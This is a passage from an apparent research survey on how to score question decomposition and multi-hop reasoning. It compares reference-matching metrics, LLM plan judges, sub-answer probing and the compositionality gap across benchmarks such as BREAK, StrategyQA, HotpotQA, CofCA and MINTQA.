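| BiaffineGP, which predicts a graph linking the question's words | 44.1% | 40.0% | 66% |
| Latent-RAT, which writes text but also learns from graphs | 46.9% | 73.3% | 86% |

CopyNet leads BiaffineGP by about 3 points on LF-EM and by about 18 on the estimate. The second figure is rough because the samples are small, but it shows that a measure can lower one system's score more than another's if it misses correct decompositions, and so hide most of the difference between them.

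In 40% of CopyNet's 30 sampled "errors", the model used a different but equivalent strategy to the reference's, and these were the largest group of wrongly failed predictions. To find how much longer the longest field goal was than the second longest, for example, the reference picks out the second longest directly, while the model removed the longest and took the longest of the rest. In another 27% of the sample, the model's steps were finer or coarser than the reference's in ways the merging rules didn't cover.

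The reference decomposition was occasionally wrong. For "How many objects are either yellow or shiny?", the reference counts the yellow objects, counts the shiny ones and adds the two numbers, so it counts a shiny yellow object twice. BiaffineGP correctly excluded the shiny objects before counting the yellow ones, but any measure of similarity would penalize its decomposition for differing from the reference.

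### How often people choose the same strategy

The BREAK studies compare a model with a person, and their figures mix differences of form with differences of strategy. A more direct test of the premise is to ask two people to decompose the same question. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test for StrategyQA, a benchmark of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that give no hint of the steps needed. For example, a sensible way to answer the title question is to compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented, but the question doesn't mention dates. The workers who wrote the decompositions could use any words they liked, so they might have disagreed often.

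Two workers decomposed each of 50 questions, and in 44 cases (88%) they followed the same reasoning. In five they reasoned differently, and in one a worker split up the wording of the question without finding a strategy. The two decompositions led to the same final answer for all 50 questions. With a sample of this size, the true rate of agreement in reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

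The procedure may have raised this figure. In StrategyQA's standard decomposition task, workers see the answer and a list of facts the question's author had in mind. Geva and colleagues included the facts because some workers would otherwise write steps that nobody could carry out, such as listing the items Aristotle used and checking whether a laptop was among them. The facts were meant as "soft guidance", but a worker who reads when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared has more or less been told the strategy. If both workers in a pair saw the same list, some of their agreement came from it.

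Another of the paper's results suggests that the hints don't explain everything. Experts answered 100 questions with access to Wikipedia and explained their answers, and their explanations matched the stored strategy 86% of the time. They could also reveal the stored decomposition, which they did on 14 questions. Even if all 14 of those matched, so did 72 of the other 86, or 84%. However, these experts were the paper's authors and knew the dataset well.

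A question can have several valid decompositions, but on short questions like StrategyQA's, which average 2.9 steps, people seem to choose the same one most of the time. Decompositions can differ in more places when a question has seven sub-questions, as in FanOutQA, and an agent with a search engine may take routes that a person wouldn't think of, like decomposition B in the presidents example. Even on StrategyQA, a judge who compared strategies perfectly would still reject perhaps one valid decomposition in ten. That error rate may be tolerable when averaging over hundreds of questions to compare systems that are far apart, but it is too high for judging a single question or ranking two systems that both score near 90%.

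Geva and colleagues had experts judge 100 of the human decompositions in their dataset directly, instead of scoring them by similarity. The experts found that 83% used a valid strategy and that the other 17% only followed the question's wording, mostly because the question already spelled out its steps. They rated 89% as "natural", meaning that someone who didn't know the answer could have written them, and found no logical flaws.

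The paper gives no accuracy figure for decompositions written by a language model, but describes them as grammatical and well structured, though often using the wrong strategy. For the question of whether a lifeboat could rescue people in the Hooke Sea, the model's sub-questions were about the sea's maximum depth, how deep a lifeboat can dive, and whether the second number was at least as large as the first. This closely resembles a good StrategyQA decomposition, since many human ones also look up two facts and compare them, so a measure based on form could easily reward it.

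The researchers tested the model's decompositions indirectly, by using them as search queries, and they worked only slightly better than the original question. Searching with the original question found 17.4% of the paragraphs that annotators had chosen as evidence, compared with 19.5% for the model's sub-questions and 28.2% for the human ones.

### Language models that match one plan to another

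Geva and colleagues compared strategies by reading them, which is slow. An LLM judge can make the same kind of comparison over a whole benchmark without a restricted vocabulary or formal notation.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares a model's plans with reference plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. Experts had previously marked the essential checkpoints in each task. GPT-5 nano turned these into short, human-readable reference plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. In the main experiment, GPT-5 nano also wrote the plans under test and judged them.

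The judge labels each step of the human plan "aligned" if one step of the model's plan has the same intent, "partial" if the model's step covers only part of it, "decomposed" if the model split it into several steps, and "missing" if the model left it out. The judge also lists the model's steps that match nothing in the human plan. The model wrote one set of plans in ordinary language and another in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation in which a step looks like a command in a program.

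| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps: aligned | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps: partial | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps: decomposed | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps: missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The "decomposed" label improves on exact match because it records a difference in granularity without treating it as an error. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that PDDL brings plans closer to human ones, and the aligned share rises by 7 points. However, the two formats are almost level, at 90.1% and 90.4%, if a step that the model split up also counts as covered. PDDL's clearer advantage is that it produces fewer extra steps.

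An extra step isn't always a bad one. For a task about finding a guide to a video game, one of the model's steps was to try another search if the first found nothing suitable. The judge listed this step as unmatched. The human plan had no such fallback, since it recorded only what was essential.

It is unclear how far to trust these labels, because Aghzal and colleagues report no figure for how well their judge agreed with them on matching plans. On two other kinds of decision, they compared the judge's answers with their own. The answers matched in 41 of 50 cases (82%) on whether an agent had completed a step, and in 43 of 50 (86%) on whether the agent had completed the whole task. Matching plans is probably harder, because the judge has to choose among four labels instead of two and decide which steps belong together.

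The study gives mixed evidence on whether plans that resemble human ones work better. When an agent carried out the plans, the human ones did best, followed closely by the PDDL ones and then by those in ordinary language, as their similarity to human plans would predict. But when the agents could write a new plan after a failure, they completed more of their steps and more of the tasks, even though the aligned share fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL. After exploring the website, they wrote plans that were less like the human ones but more practical.

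Part of this fall may come from the instructions. An agent that decided to keep its old plan was told to list only the remaining steps, so the judge could have counted the finished ones as missing. This could explain the PDDL plans, where missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, but not the plans in ordinary language, where missing steps hardly changed and the shares of split and extra steps both rose.

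### When someone else has to use the plan

Someone who only wants to know a shop's opening hours has no reason to care whether the agent planned like a human. Similarity to a human plan is a fairer measure when the user wants the plan itself.

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) describes such a case, in which a model turns call-centre managers' questions about their calls into plans for other software to run. Each step specifies a tool (a database query, a search through call transcripts, or a language model that combines results), an instruction for the tool, and the earlier steps it depends on. The software runs independent steps in parallel, so a missing dependency can spoil the result without any error message. For each question, the researchers refined a plan with language models, and experts then reviewed and corrected it to produce a "best" plan.

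Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compares a new plan with the best one step by step. Precision is the share of the new plan's steps that match, and recall is the share of the best plan's steps that the new plan covers. If the best plan has six steps and the new one has five, of which four match, then precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. That score counts as "acceptable", and a plan needs an F1 above 0.85 to reach the top two of the seven grades. Among 14 models tested on 500 queries, o3-mini did best, and only about half of its plans reached the top two grades.

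Nathan and colleagues also scored the plans on seven separate qualities, including whether each step could run and whether the whole plan would answer the query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best total, 84.8 out of 100, but with the same prompt only 30% of its plans reached the top two grades for similarity to the best plan. A plan can apparently do well on most of the separate requirements and still divide the work differently from the best plan. The judge used the best plan as a guide for both scores, so these results don't compare scoring with a reference to scoring without one.

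Scoring by similarity can also be fair when other agents have to carry out the parts of a task or an auditor has to check them. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty arithmetic problems of the form (*a* op *b*) op (*c* op *d*), where "op" stands for an operation such as addition. The reference decomposition always has three steps: compute each of the two brackets, then combine the results. The model solved every problem under two policies, one that broke the problem into steps and one that did it all at once. The benchmark's "delegation fidelity" is the share of the reference's intermediate results that appear in the model's output.

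Both policies got all 20 final answers right, so they would tie if only final answers were scored. On fidelity, the step-by-step policy scored 1.00 and the all-at-once policy 0.37. An all-at-once answer gives a coordinator nothing to hand to another agent and an auditor no intermediate result to check, which Chen and colleagues argue is what matters in a system of several agents.

The score can penalize a correct decomposition that differs from the reference. In (3 + 5) × (10 − 4), an invented example, the reference results are 8, 6 and 48. A model that reports only 48 recovers one of the three, for a fidelity of 0.33, which is close to what the all-at-once policy scored. Another model might work out 10 − 4 = 6, then 3 × 6 = 18 and 5 × 6 = 30, and add the last two to get 48. Every step is correct and another agent could do any of them, but the model's fidelity is only 0.67 because it never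 produces the 8. The score measures whether a model exposed the expected intermediate results, which is appropriate when other agents are waiting for those results but too strict when they only need some sensible division of the work. The experiment can't show how often this would matter, because it used one model and problems with an obvious structure.

A third use is imitation. *APEX-Searcher*, for example, rewards a model in training for covering the human sub-questions. For a developer who does this, similarity directly measures whether the model has learned to plan as the annotators did. The developer has to test separately whether planning this way leads to better answers.

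### Adding more references

A benchmark could make similarity scoring fairer by storing several strategies for a question instead of only one. The system would then get its highest score against any of them, as with alternative answers under token F1. If the benchmark stored both decompositions of the presidents question, both A and B would get full marks.

Collecting a second decomposition adds a new strategy for only some questions. If StrategyQA had kept both workers' versions of its 50 questions, it would have gained a second line of reasoning for five of them. Wolfson and colleagues paid workers $0.40 per question, so a second decomposition of every question in BREAK would cost about $34,000. Many of these would probably repeat the original strategy. The expense is easier to justify for questions where a pilot study finds real disagreement.

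Language models can write alternatives more cheaply. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to plan each task in several different ways before the agent starts. A program discards any plan that names a nonexistent tool or contains circular dependencies. It then keeps only the milestones that appear in a majority of the remaining plans (at least three out of five). The milestones form a graph, and the agent gets credit for a milestone only after reaching the ones that come before it.

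This allows for detours and, where order doesn't matter, for different orders. It works less well when a question has two complete strategies. Suppose three of five plans for the presidents question follow decomposition A and two follow B. The majority rule keeps A's milestones, and a system that follows B fails to reach them, just as it would if A were the only reference. If the plans are split among more strategies and none has a majority, the rule keeps only what the strategies share, and A and B share almost nothing. Keeping each plan as a separate reference would avoid this, but would also mean accepting any bad plan that passes the program's checks.

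Shi and colleagues found that their method separated four models more clearly than a judge who read each whole trajectory at once. Their index of separation rose from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, and from 0.032 to 0.086 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But a scoring method can also increase separation for bad reasons, such as penalizing models that choose unusual routes. A fairer test would be to give the method trajectories that experts consider valid but unconventional, and count how many it marks down.

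Normalising the steps would still be useful with several references, because otherwise each strategy would need a separate reference for every way of wording it. Neither normalising steps nor adding references helps a system that finds a valid strategy nobody wrote down. To credit that system, an evaluator has to judge whether the steps themselves are good, rather than whether they match a reference.

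## Scoring the answers to the sub-questions

Sub-answers are easier to score than sub-questions because the right answer stays the same however a system words the question. Evaluators collect sub-answers in two ways, but papers often describe both as testing a model's reasoning steps.

*MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the highest point in the country that hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics. The sub-questions ask which country hosted the games (Canada) and what that country's highest point is (Mount Logan).

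- Posing: the evaluator puts each reference sub-question to the model as a question of its own, separately from the original.
- Marking: the evaluator gives the system only the original question and then marks the sub-answers in its trajectory.

Posing the sub-questions directly works on any model that can answer questions, including one whose reasoning is hidden, and measures what the model can do once somebody else has split up the question. Marking the sub-answers measures what the system wrote while working on the original question, but it requires a visible trajectory and a way to pair the system's sub-answers with the correct ones. Some benchmarks fall between the two and give the model the reference sub-questions in order, so that it follows the benchmark's plan.

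Some reference decompositions don't include sub-answers. *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2023) points out that BREAK has sub-questions but no answers to score against.

### Three systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether three of the leading systems of the time, when they could answer a multi-hop question, could also answer the simpler sub-questions inside it. They used HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, whose writers worked from two Wikipedia paragraphs, one of which mentions the subject of the other. That subject is the bridge. A system receives both paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones.

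A program split each question in two, taking the bridge as the answer to the first sub-question and the original answer as the answer to the second. An annotator then discarded questions that had a wrong answer or didn't need several hops, and corrected faulty sub-questions and sub-answers. This produced 1,000 verified examples.

One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A system answered the original question correctly with "1999", but answered *True Lies* to the sub-question about which film it was.

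With one original question and two sub-questions, there are eight combinations of right and wrong answers. These are the percentages of the 1,000 examples in each combination, with answers marked by exact match.

| Original question | Sub-question 1 | Sub-question 2 | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
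| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the original questions correctly (23.0 + 9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5). For 60.4% of these, it got at least one sub-question wrong ((9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5) / 58.1). The figure is 50.4% for DecompRC, which answers questions by splitting them up, and 49.8% for CogQA.

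Some of these failures come from strict marking. Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that accepts an answer if its token F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when either the answer or the reference answer contains the other. This lets "1986 to 2013" pass for "from 1986 to 2013". The rates fall but are still high, at 48.9% for DFGN, 38.4% for DecompRC and 38.9% for CogQA.

The paper attributes this to word matching. In the failed cases, the wording of the second sub-question often resembled the text around the answer. A system could find "1999" by looking for a year near "Guns N' Roses" without working out which film the question meant.

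That explanation fits the largest group of failures, in which only the first sub-answer is wrong, but not all of them. The second sub-question has the same answer as the original and should be easier, because it names the film. DFGN still got it wrong in (9.7 + 7.5) / 58.1 = 29.6% of the cases where it had answered the original correctly, and in 25.9% under the looser rule. Skipping a hop can't explain these errors, because naming the film leaves no hop to skip. These systems had presumably learned from HotpotQA's long questions and were less reliable on short ones. So part of the 60.4% reflects how the systems handled the new wording and is weak evidence of how they reached their original answers.

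### Right sub-answers, wrong final answer

The same table also shows the opposite failure. DFGN answered both sub-questions correctly in 23.0 + 4.9 = 27.9% of the examples, and in 4.9 / 27.9 = 17.6% of those it got the original question wrong. The corresponding error rates for DecompRC and CogQA are 8.7% and 11.9%.

Press and colleagues named this failure the "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Later papers report it as a percentage of different totals, which makes their figures easy to misread. DFGN got both sub-answers right but the final answer wrong on 4.9% of all examples, which is 17.6% of the examples with two correct sub-answers and 11.7% of those with a wrong final answer.

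In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) calculate their score with the number of cases in which the model gets every part right as the denominator. They used four tasks with 100 examples each. One task was to go from a book to its author's birth year. Larger models did better, but only up to a point.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
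| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

The gap didn't shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The bigger improvement was from GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about either model to isolate the cause.

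*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) may explain why size helps so little. Its review of earlier work identifies the second hop as the bottleneck, since larger models show clearer internal signs of having found the bridge but are hardly better at using it. The typical mistakes reported in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) fit this account. Qwen3-1.7B answered both parts of all 20 test chains correctly but only 12 of the combined questions. It and two other small models tended to stop at the bridge, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

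A model can also get a sub-question right by luck, so a later failure on the whole question may be due to missing knowledge. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question only if the model answers each sub-question correctly on its own and also gives the right answer to several paraphrases of each underlying fact. The paraphrase check removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check. Leaving it out raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

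Large differences between models remained after both checks. On questions that combine two facts, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, three small open models with about equally stable knowledge failed in 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 cases. The samples are small, but the difference between the first and last models is too large to attribute to chance. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from having to answer immediately, and an agent that writes down each sub-answer before using it should fail less often.

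Most of these figures come from small open models, and the rest come from models released in 2024 and 2025. They show that the failure persisted in models newer than the 2020 systems, but the rates may be different for the strongest models of late 2026.

### The same questions with a newer model

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested Gemma-3-27B on the questions that Tang, Ng and Tung had verified. When everything was in English, 7% of the model's correct final answers came with a wrong answer to only the first sub-question, 2% to only the second, and 3% to both. The total of 12% is far below the 49.8–60.4% for the older systems.

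The model's ability probably explains only part of this result. It received just the two relevant documents, without the eight distracting ones. Meng and colleagues had also removed every question that their models could answer with any of the required documents missing. This left 1,312 of the original 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so more than three-fifths didn't need every document. The filtering had already removed some of the lucky or remembered answers that would have counted as unsupported.

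The rate rose again when the documents were in a different language from the question. For questions in Chinese, 33% of the correct final answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question alone. The paper also reports that up to 18% of the wrong final answers came with right sub-answers, but this can't be compared with o4-mini's 18%, which has a different base.

### Whole chains on altered facts

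A model may answer a question about a real film from memory without reading the documents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *CofCA* by changing the facts. They used GPT-4 to replace the names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages, and changed the wording by translating the text into Chinese and back. In one example, the English director Elliott Lester, known for *Blitz*, became Marvin Kellaway, known for *Flashstrike*. People checked the results. The benchmark has 900 questions with two, three or four hops, and 2,700 sub-questions.

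GPT-4 scored 69.9% by exact match on a sample of HotpotQA and 53.1% on *CofCA*'s two-hop questions. This gap overstates the effect of memory, because the two sets contain different questions. When the researchers altered passages from HotpotQA itself, GPT-4 fell from 71.4% to 63.5% and o1-preview from 78.4% to 68.2%. Awkward wording in the altered passages may have caused part of these drops.

Wu and colleagues had the models answer the reference sub-questions in sequence and sorted the two-hop results into the same eight combinations that Tang, Ng and Tung used. This report groups those combinations into four, then gives the two failure rates they imply.

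| | o1-preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right, both sub-answers right | 45.2% | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Final answer right, a sub-answer wrong | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Final answer wrong, both sub-answers right | 9.8% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Final answer wrong, a sub-answer wrong | 36.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Correct final answers with a wrong sub-answer | 16.5% | 18.1% | 57.1% |
| Wrong final answers where both sub-answers were right | 17.8% | 25.3% | 41.2% |

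GPT-4 followed a correct chain on only 36.3% of the questions, mainly because of wrong final answers, which final-answer scoring already penalises. Among its correct answers, about four in five had two correct sub-answers. The paper stresses the 36.3% figure and concludes that GPT-4's performance is inflated, but this criticism fits GPT-3.5 much better.

Exact match probably makes all of these rates too high, because it rejects correct answers such as "4 August 2002" when the reference is "2002". Such errors accumulate when a benchmark requires every sub-answer to be right. If marking wrongly rejects 5% of correct sub-answers, and these errors are independent, it will fail about 10% of perfect two-step chains and 30% of perfect seven-step chains.

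*CofCA* also combines the steps into one score for the whole chain. It multiplies the precision of the final answer by the precision of every sub-answer, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products:

- Joint score = −log(2PR / (P + R)), where P and R are the products

A higher score is worse. If the final answer and both sub-answers each have a precision and recall of 0.8, both products are 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and the score, using natural logarithms, is 0.67. If a single sub-answer scores 0, the product is 0 and its logarithm has no finite value, so the researchers presumably applied the formula to averages over the dataset. In that case, readers can't tell from the score whether errors in the sub-answers and final answers occurred on the same questions.

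Longer chains also score worse automatically, because each hop adds another factor below 1. GPT-4's joint score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.7 on two-hop questions to 2.3 on four-hop questions. If average answer quality had stayed the same, going from three factors to five would have raised the score to only about 1.2. The rest of the rise is evidence that GPT-4 did worse on the individual steps of longer chains. The exact-match version also divides twice the product of the scores by their sum, so even a perfect chain scores worse when it has more hops.

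### Giving the model the right sub-questions

*MINTQA* uses its stored sub-questions mainly to find out what limits a model's performance. It has 28,366 questions with one to four hops, made from chains of facts in the database Wikidata. One part of the dataset varies how often the facts appear in Wikipedia, and the other varies how recently they entered Wikidata. He et al. compared the final-answer scores of models that wrote their own sub-questions with those of models that received the reference ones.

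| Model and question set | Own sub-questions | Reference sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, popular and obscure facts | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, popular and obscure facts | 54.1% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, old and new facts | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, old and new facts | 16.7% | 23.2% |

On the first set, the smaller model scored nearly as well as the larger one when given the right sub-questions, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from planning. On the second set, no plan could make up for facts the models had never learned. Models given both the reference sub-questions and the documents that answered them scored above 90% on both sets.

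Reference sub-questions can reveal answers as well as the plan. For example, "What is the highest point in Canada?" contains the answer to the previous sub-question. If the stored sub-questions contain earlier answers like this, part of the improvement comes from those answers.

### Marking the system's own steps

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Answer*, score the sub-answers that the system produces in its own run. They built a pipeline in which one module plans the sub-questions, another answers them in order, and a third works out the final answer from those sub-answers. They also used language models to write reference plans and sub-answers for 8,394 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

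Their metric pairs the system's steps with the reference steps by meaning and position. Two steps can match only if their similarity, as measured by a small language model, is above 0.7. The metric then calculates three numbers:

- Plan score = total similarity of the matched steps / number of reference steps
- Sub-answer score = total F1 of the matched sub-answers / number of reference steps
- Combined score = 2 × plan score × sub-answer score / (plan score + sub-answer score)

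The paper's example question is how many campuses there are in the institution that runs the Desert Studies Center. The system's two steps have similarities of 0.94 and 0.82 to the reference steps, for a plan score of 0.88. The system correctly names California State University but gives 23 as the number of campuses, while the reference answer is 12, so its sub-answer score is 0.5. The combined score is 0.64, while final-answer scoring would give 0. California State University did have 23 campuses for many years, so the system was probably right and the reference wrong. With a correct reference, the combined score would have been 0.94.

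Results with this method depended heavily on the question type. The next table covers only runs with a correct final answer and a plan that fully matched the reference. A run counts as having a wrong step if its sub-answer score is 0.5 or lower.

| Question type | All steps right, share of test set | A step wrong, share of test set | Unsupported share of these correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 27.8% | 2.2% | 7% |
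| 2WikiMultihopQA, bridge | 34.0% | 2.2% | 6% |
| *MuSiQue*, bridge | 20.8% | 1.6% | 7% |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 38.0% | 26.4% | 41% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | 30.8% | 29.8% | 49% |

A comparison question might ask which of two people was born first. A system can get both birth dates wrong and still answer correctly, whereas a mistake about the bridge entity in a bridge question usually makes the final answer wrong.

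Tang, Ng and Tung also used HotpotQA's bridge questions, and their unsupported share was 38–60%, compared with 7% here. The systems differ too much for a clean comparison, and this pipeline builds its final answer from its sub-answers, so an error is likely to carry through. Still, the contrast is a reason not to quote the older figures as the share of answers that systems reach through faulty steps, since they measure how often a system failed a separate test.

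Scoring the steps can also reveal progress that is less visible in the final-answer scores. On questions about which of two people lived longer, giving the pipeline access to search raised the F1 of its final answers only from 50.4 to 56.8, but raised the combined step score from 11.9 to 76.1. Without search, the pipeline had apparently guessed between the two names and was right about half the time.

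Like any comparison with a single reference plan, the metric can penalize a different valid strategy, because an unmatched step receives no credit. It matched every step for 84.4% of HotpotQA plans, 95.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA plans and 69.4% of plans for MuSiQue, which has longer questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit systems that don't produce an explicit plan. Using F1 introduces further errors. Human markers judged 68.8% of the sub-answers on HotpotQA correct, while the metric gave 55.8%, partly because "McComb" gets only partial credit when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi".

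A simpler check, such as counting hops, wouldn't replace this kind of marking. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that some chains, including some from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were only partly correct even when they had the same number of hops as the reference.

### Whether the model needed the sub-answer

A model that fails a sub-question may still have reasoned its way to the final answer, though the usual inference is that it can't have. It may have used another valid strategy. For example, a system that finds both presidents on a list of men born in Virginia doesn't need to determine where Jefferson was born. The model may also have failed because of the sub-question's wording, as DFGN seems to have done.

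Meng and colleagues provide direct evidence against the inference. They looked at cases in which Gemma had answered the original question correctly but failed the first sub-question. To measure how much each document contributed, they deleted parts of the text and checked how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The document containing the bridge still accounted for at least a third of the total contribution, and in most settings its share was higher than in cases where the model had answered everything correctly. Adding other documents on the same topic also hurt the model more than adding random ones. Gemma was evidently using the document containing the bridge, even though it couldn't answer the sub-question about it.

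People also get separate sub-questions wrong. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, gave crowd workers questions from 2WikiMultihopQA along with the relevant paragraphs. The workers answered 84.1% of the single-hop questions and 80.2% of the multi-hop ones correctly. If each multi-hop question had required two sub-answers, with independent errors at the single-hop rate, they would have got about 71% right. There were five or six questions per task, so the difference is only suggestive. The workers' common mistakes, such as answering a "when" question with a person's name, were lapses of attention more than gaps in reasoning.

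A correct answer to a sub-question is also weak evidence, because a model can know a fact without using it. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a technique that translates a model's internal state at each layer into words. When Llama 3 correctly turned an English word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't appear. The model may have learned a direct link from films to years, although the technique can miss information stored in another form. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work showing that a model can also retrieve the intermediate answer correctly and then fail to use it in its later layers.

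Marking a trajectory avoids some of these problems because the sub-answers come from the run itself, but not every error in a run affects the result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in models' written reasoning relied on earlier steps, and found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer. Many were on paths that the model had abandoned. An evaluator who fails a run for any wrong sub-answer would penalise a system for exploring and correcting itself. Even when an error is connected to the final answer in the text, the written reasoning may not be what produced that answer.

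Benchmark designers have tried to strengthen the inference by removing other ways to reach the answer. *MINTQA* excludes a chain of facts if the database links an early item directly to a much later one. As the paper states the rule, the link must skip at least two intermediate items, so a two-hop question with a direct link from start to finish wouldn't be excluded. An adversarial version of HotpotQA, which Zhu and colleagues use to test their system, adds paragraphs designed to fool a model that relies on shortcuts, without changing the correct answer. Removing questions that models can answer with a document missing is a more direct test, but it shows only that those models needed every document for the questions that remain.

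Altering the facts stops a system from answering from memory but blocks few other shortcuts. If a program renamed the band, the film and the actor in the Guns N' Roses question, the year would still appear next to the band's new name, and a system could find it by matching words.

Human checks could support the inference, but the checkers would have to confirm that each sub-question is indispensable, meaning that every valid strategy needs its answer. The annotators for Tang, Ng and Tung confirmed only that each sub-question was a valid part of the original question. Sub-questions are plausibly indispensable in many bridge questions, where a system has to identify the film somehow. This is harder to establish when a question allows a search from either end, and the checker may overlook a route that an agent would find.

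Wrong answers to posed sub-questions are still a rough warning sign that a model's final answer is wrong. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) posed sub-questions to a small model, T5, and marked its answers by hand. T5 answered 85.1% of the sub-questions correctly when its final answer was right and 64.4% when it was wrong. Seeing the sub-questions and T5's answers to them also made people slightly better at predicting whether its final answer was correct. Their accuracy rose from 58.2% to 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

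## Judging steps without a reference decomposition

Without a reference, a step can be good in several senses, and a run can do well on some while failing others.

### Five criteria for a good step

- Relevant and sound: a true answer to the sub-question would be a logical step towards answering the original question.
- Answerable: the sources available to the system contain the answer, or facts from which it follows.
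- Sufficient: true answers to all the sub-questions, properly combined, settle the original question.
- Supported: each claim the system makes follows from the evidence it retrieved.
- Helpful: the step makes the system more likely to reach the correct final answer.

An evaluator can check the first two for one sub-question at a time, but has to judge sufficiency for the whole set. The last two depend on what the system did with its sub-questions. The question about the birth states of the first and third presidents gives an example of each failure.

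| Criterion | A step or plan that fails it |
|---|---|
| Relevant and sound | "Who was the second US president?" |
| Answerable | "Who are all the people ever born in Virginia?" |
| Sufficient | A plan that asks only where Washington was born |
| Supported | "The third president was James Madison", written after reading a page that lists him as the fourth |
| Helpful | A second search for Washington's birthplace after the first one found it |

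Asking for a complete list of people born in Virginia is logically sound, because the list would settle the question, but no source has one. Decompositions A and B both meet all five criteria, although B's plan is sufficient only because at least one of the two men is on its list of presidents. The run that mistook Madison for the third president asked the same sub-questions as A, so it meets the first three criteria, but the mistake makes it fail the fourth.

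A small change of wording can make a relevant sub-question unsound. *RISE* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that needed the release year of the film *The Book of Eli* (2010) but asked for its production year (2009). In the paper's method, a model critiques each sub-question and its answer for relevance and usefulness, and goes back a step if the pair fails. The paper also uses GPT-4o to rate whole decompositions for conciseness, rationality, sequencing and goal orientation. None of this requires a reference decomposition, but a conciseness score would presumably favour B over A because B has fewer steps.

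### Helpfulness and the final answer

The fifth criterion has the most exact definition. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, worked on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They found it hard to make notions such as "simpler" and "logically related" precise, so they judged sub-questions by their effect. Let *f* be the model, *v* the image, *q* the question, *a* the correct answer, and *D* the sub-questions with their answers. Then *D* is good if

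p_f(*a* | *v*, *q*, *D*) > p_f(*a* | *v*, *q*)

In words, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability after seeing *D* than before. In their experiments, Khan and colleagues used a simpler test, which *D* passes if the model answers correctly after seeing it.

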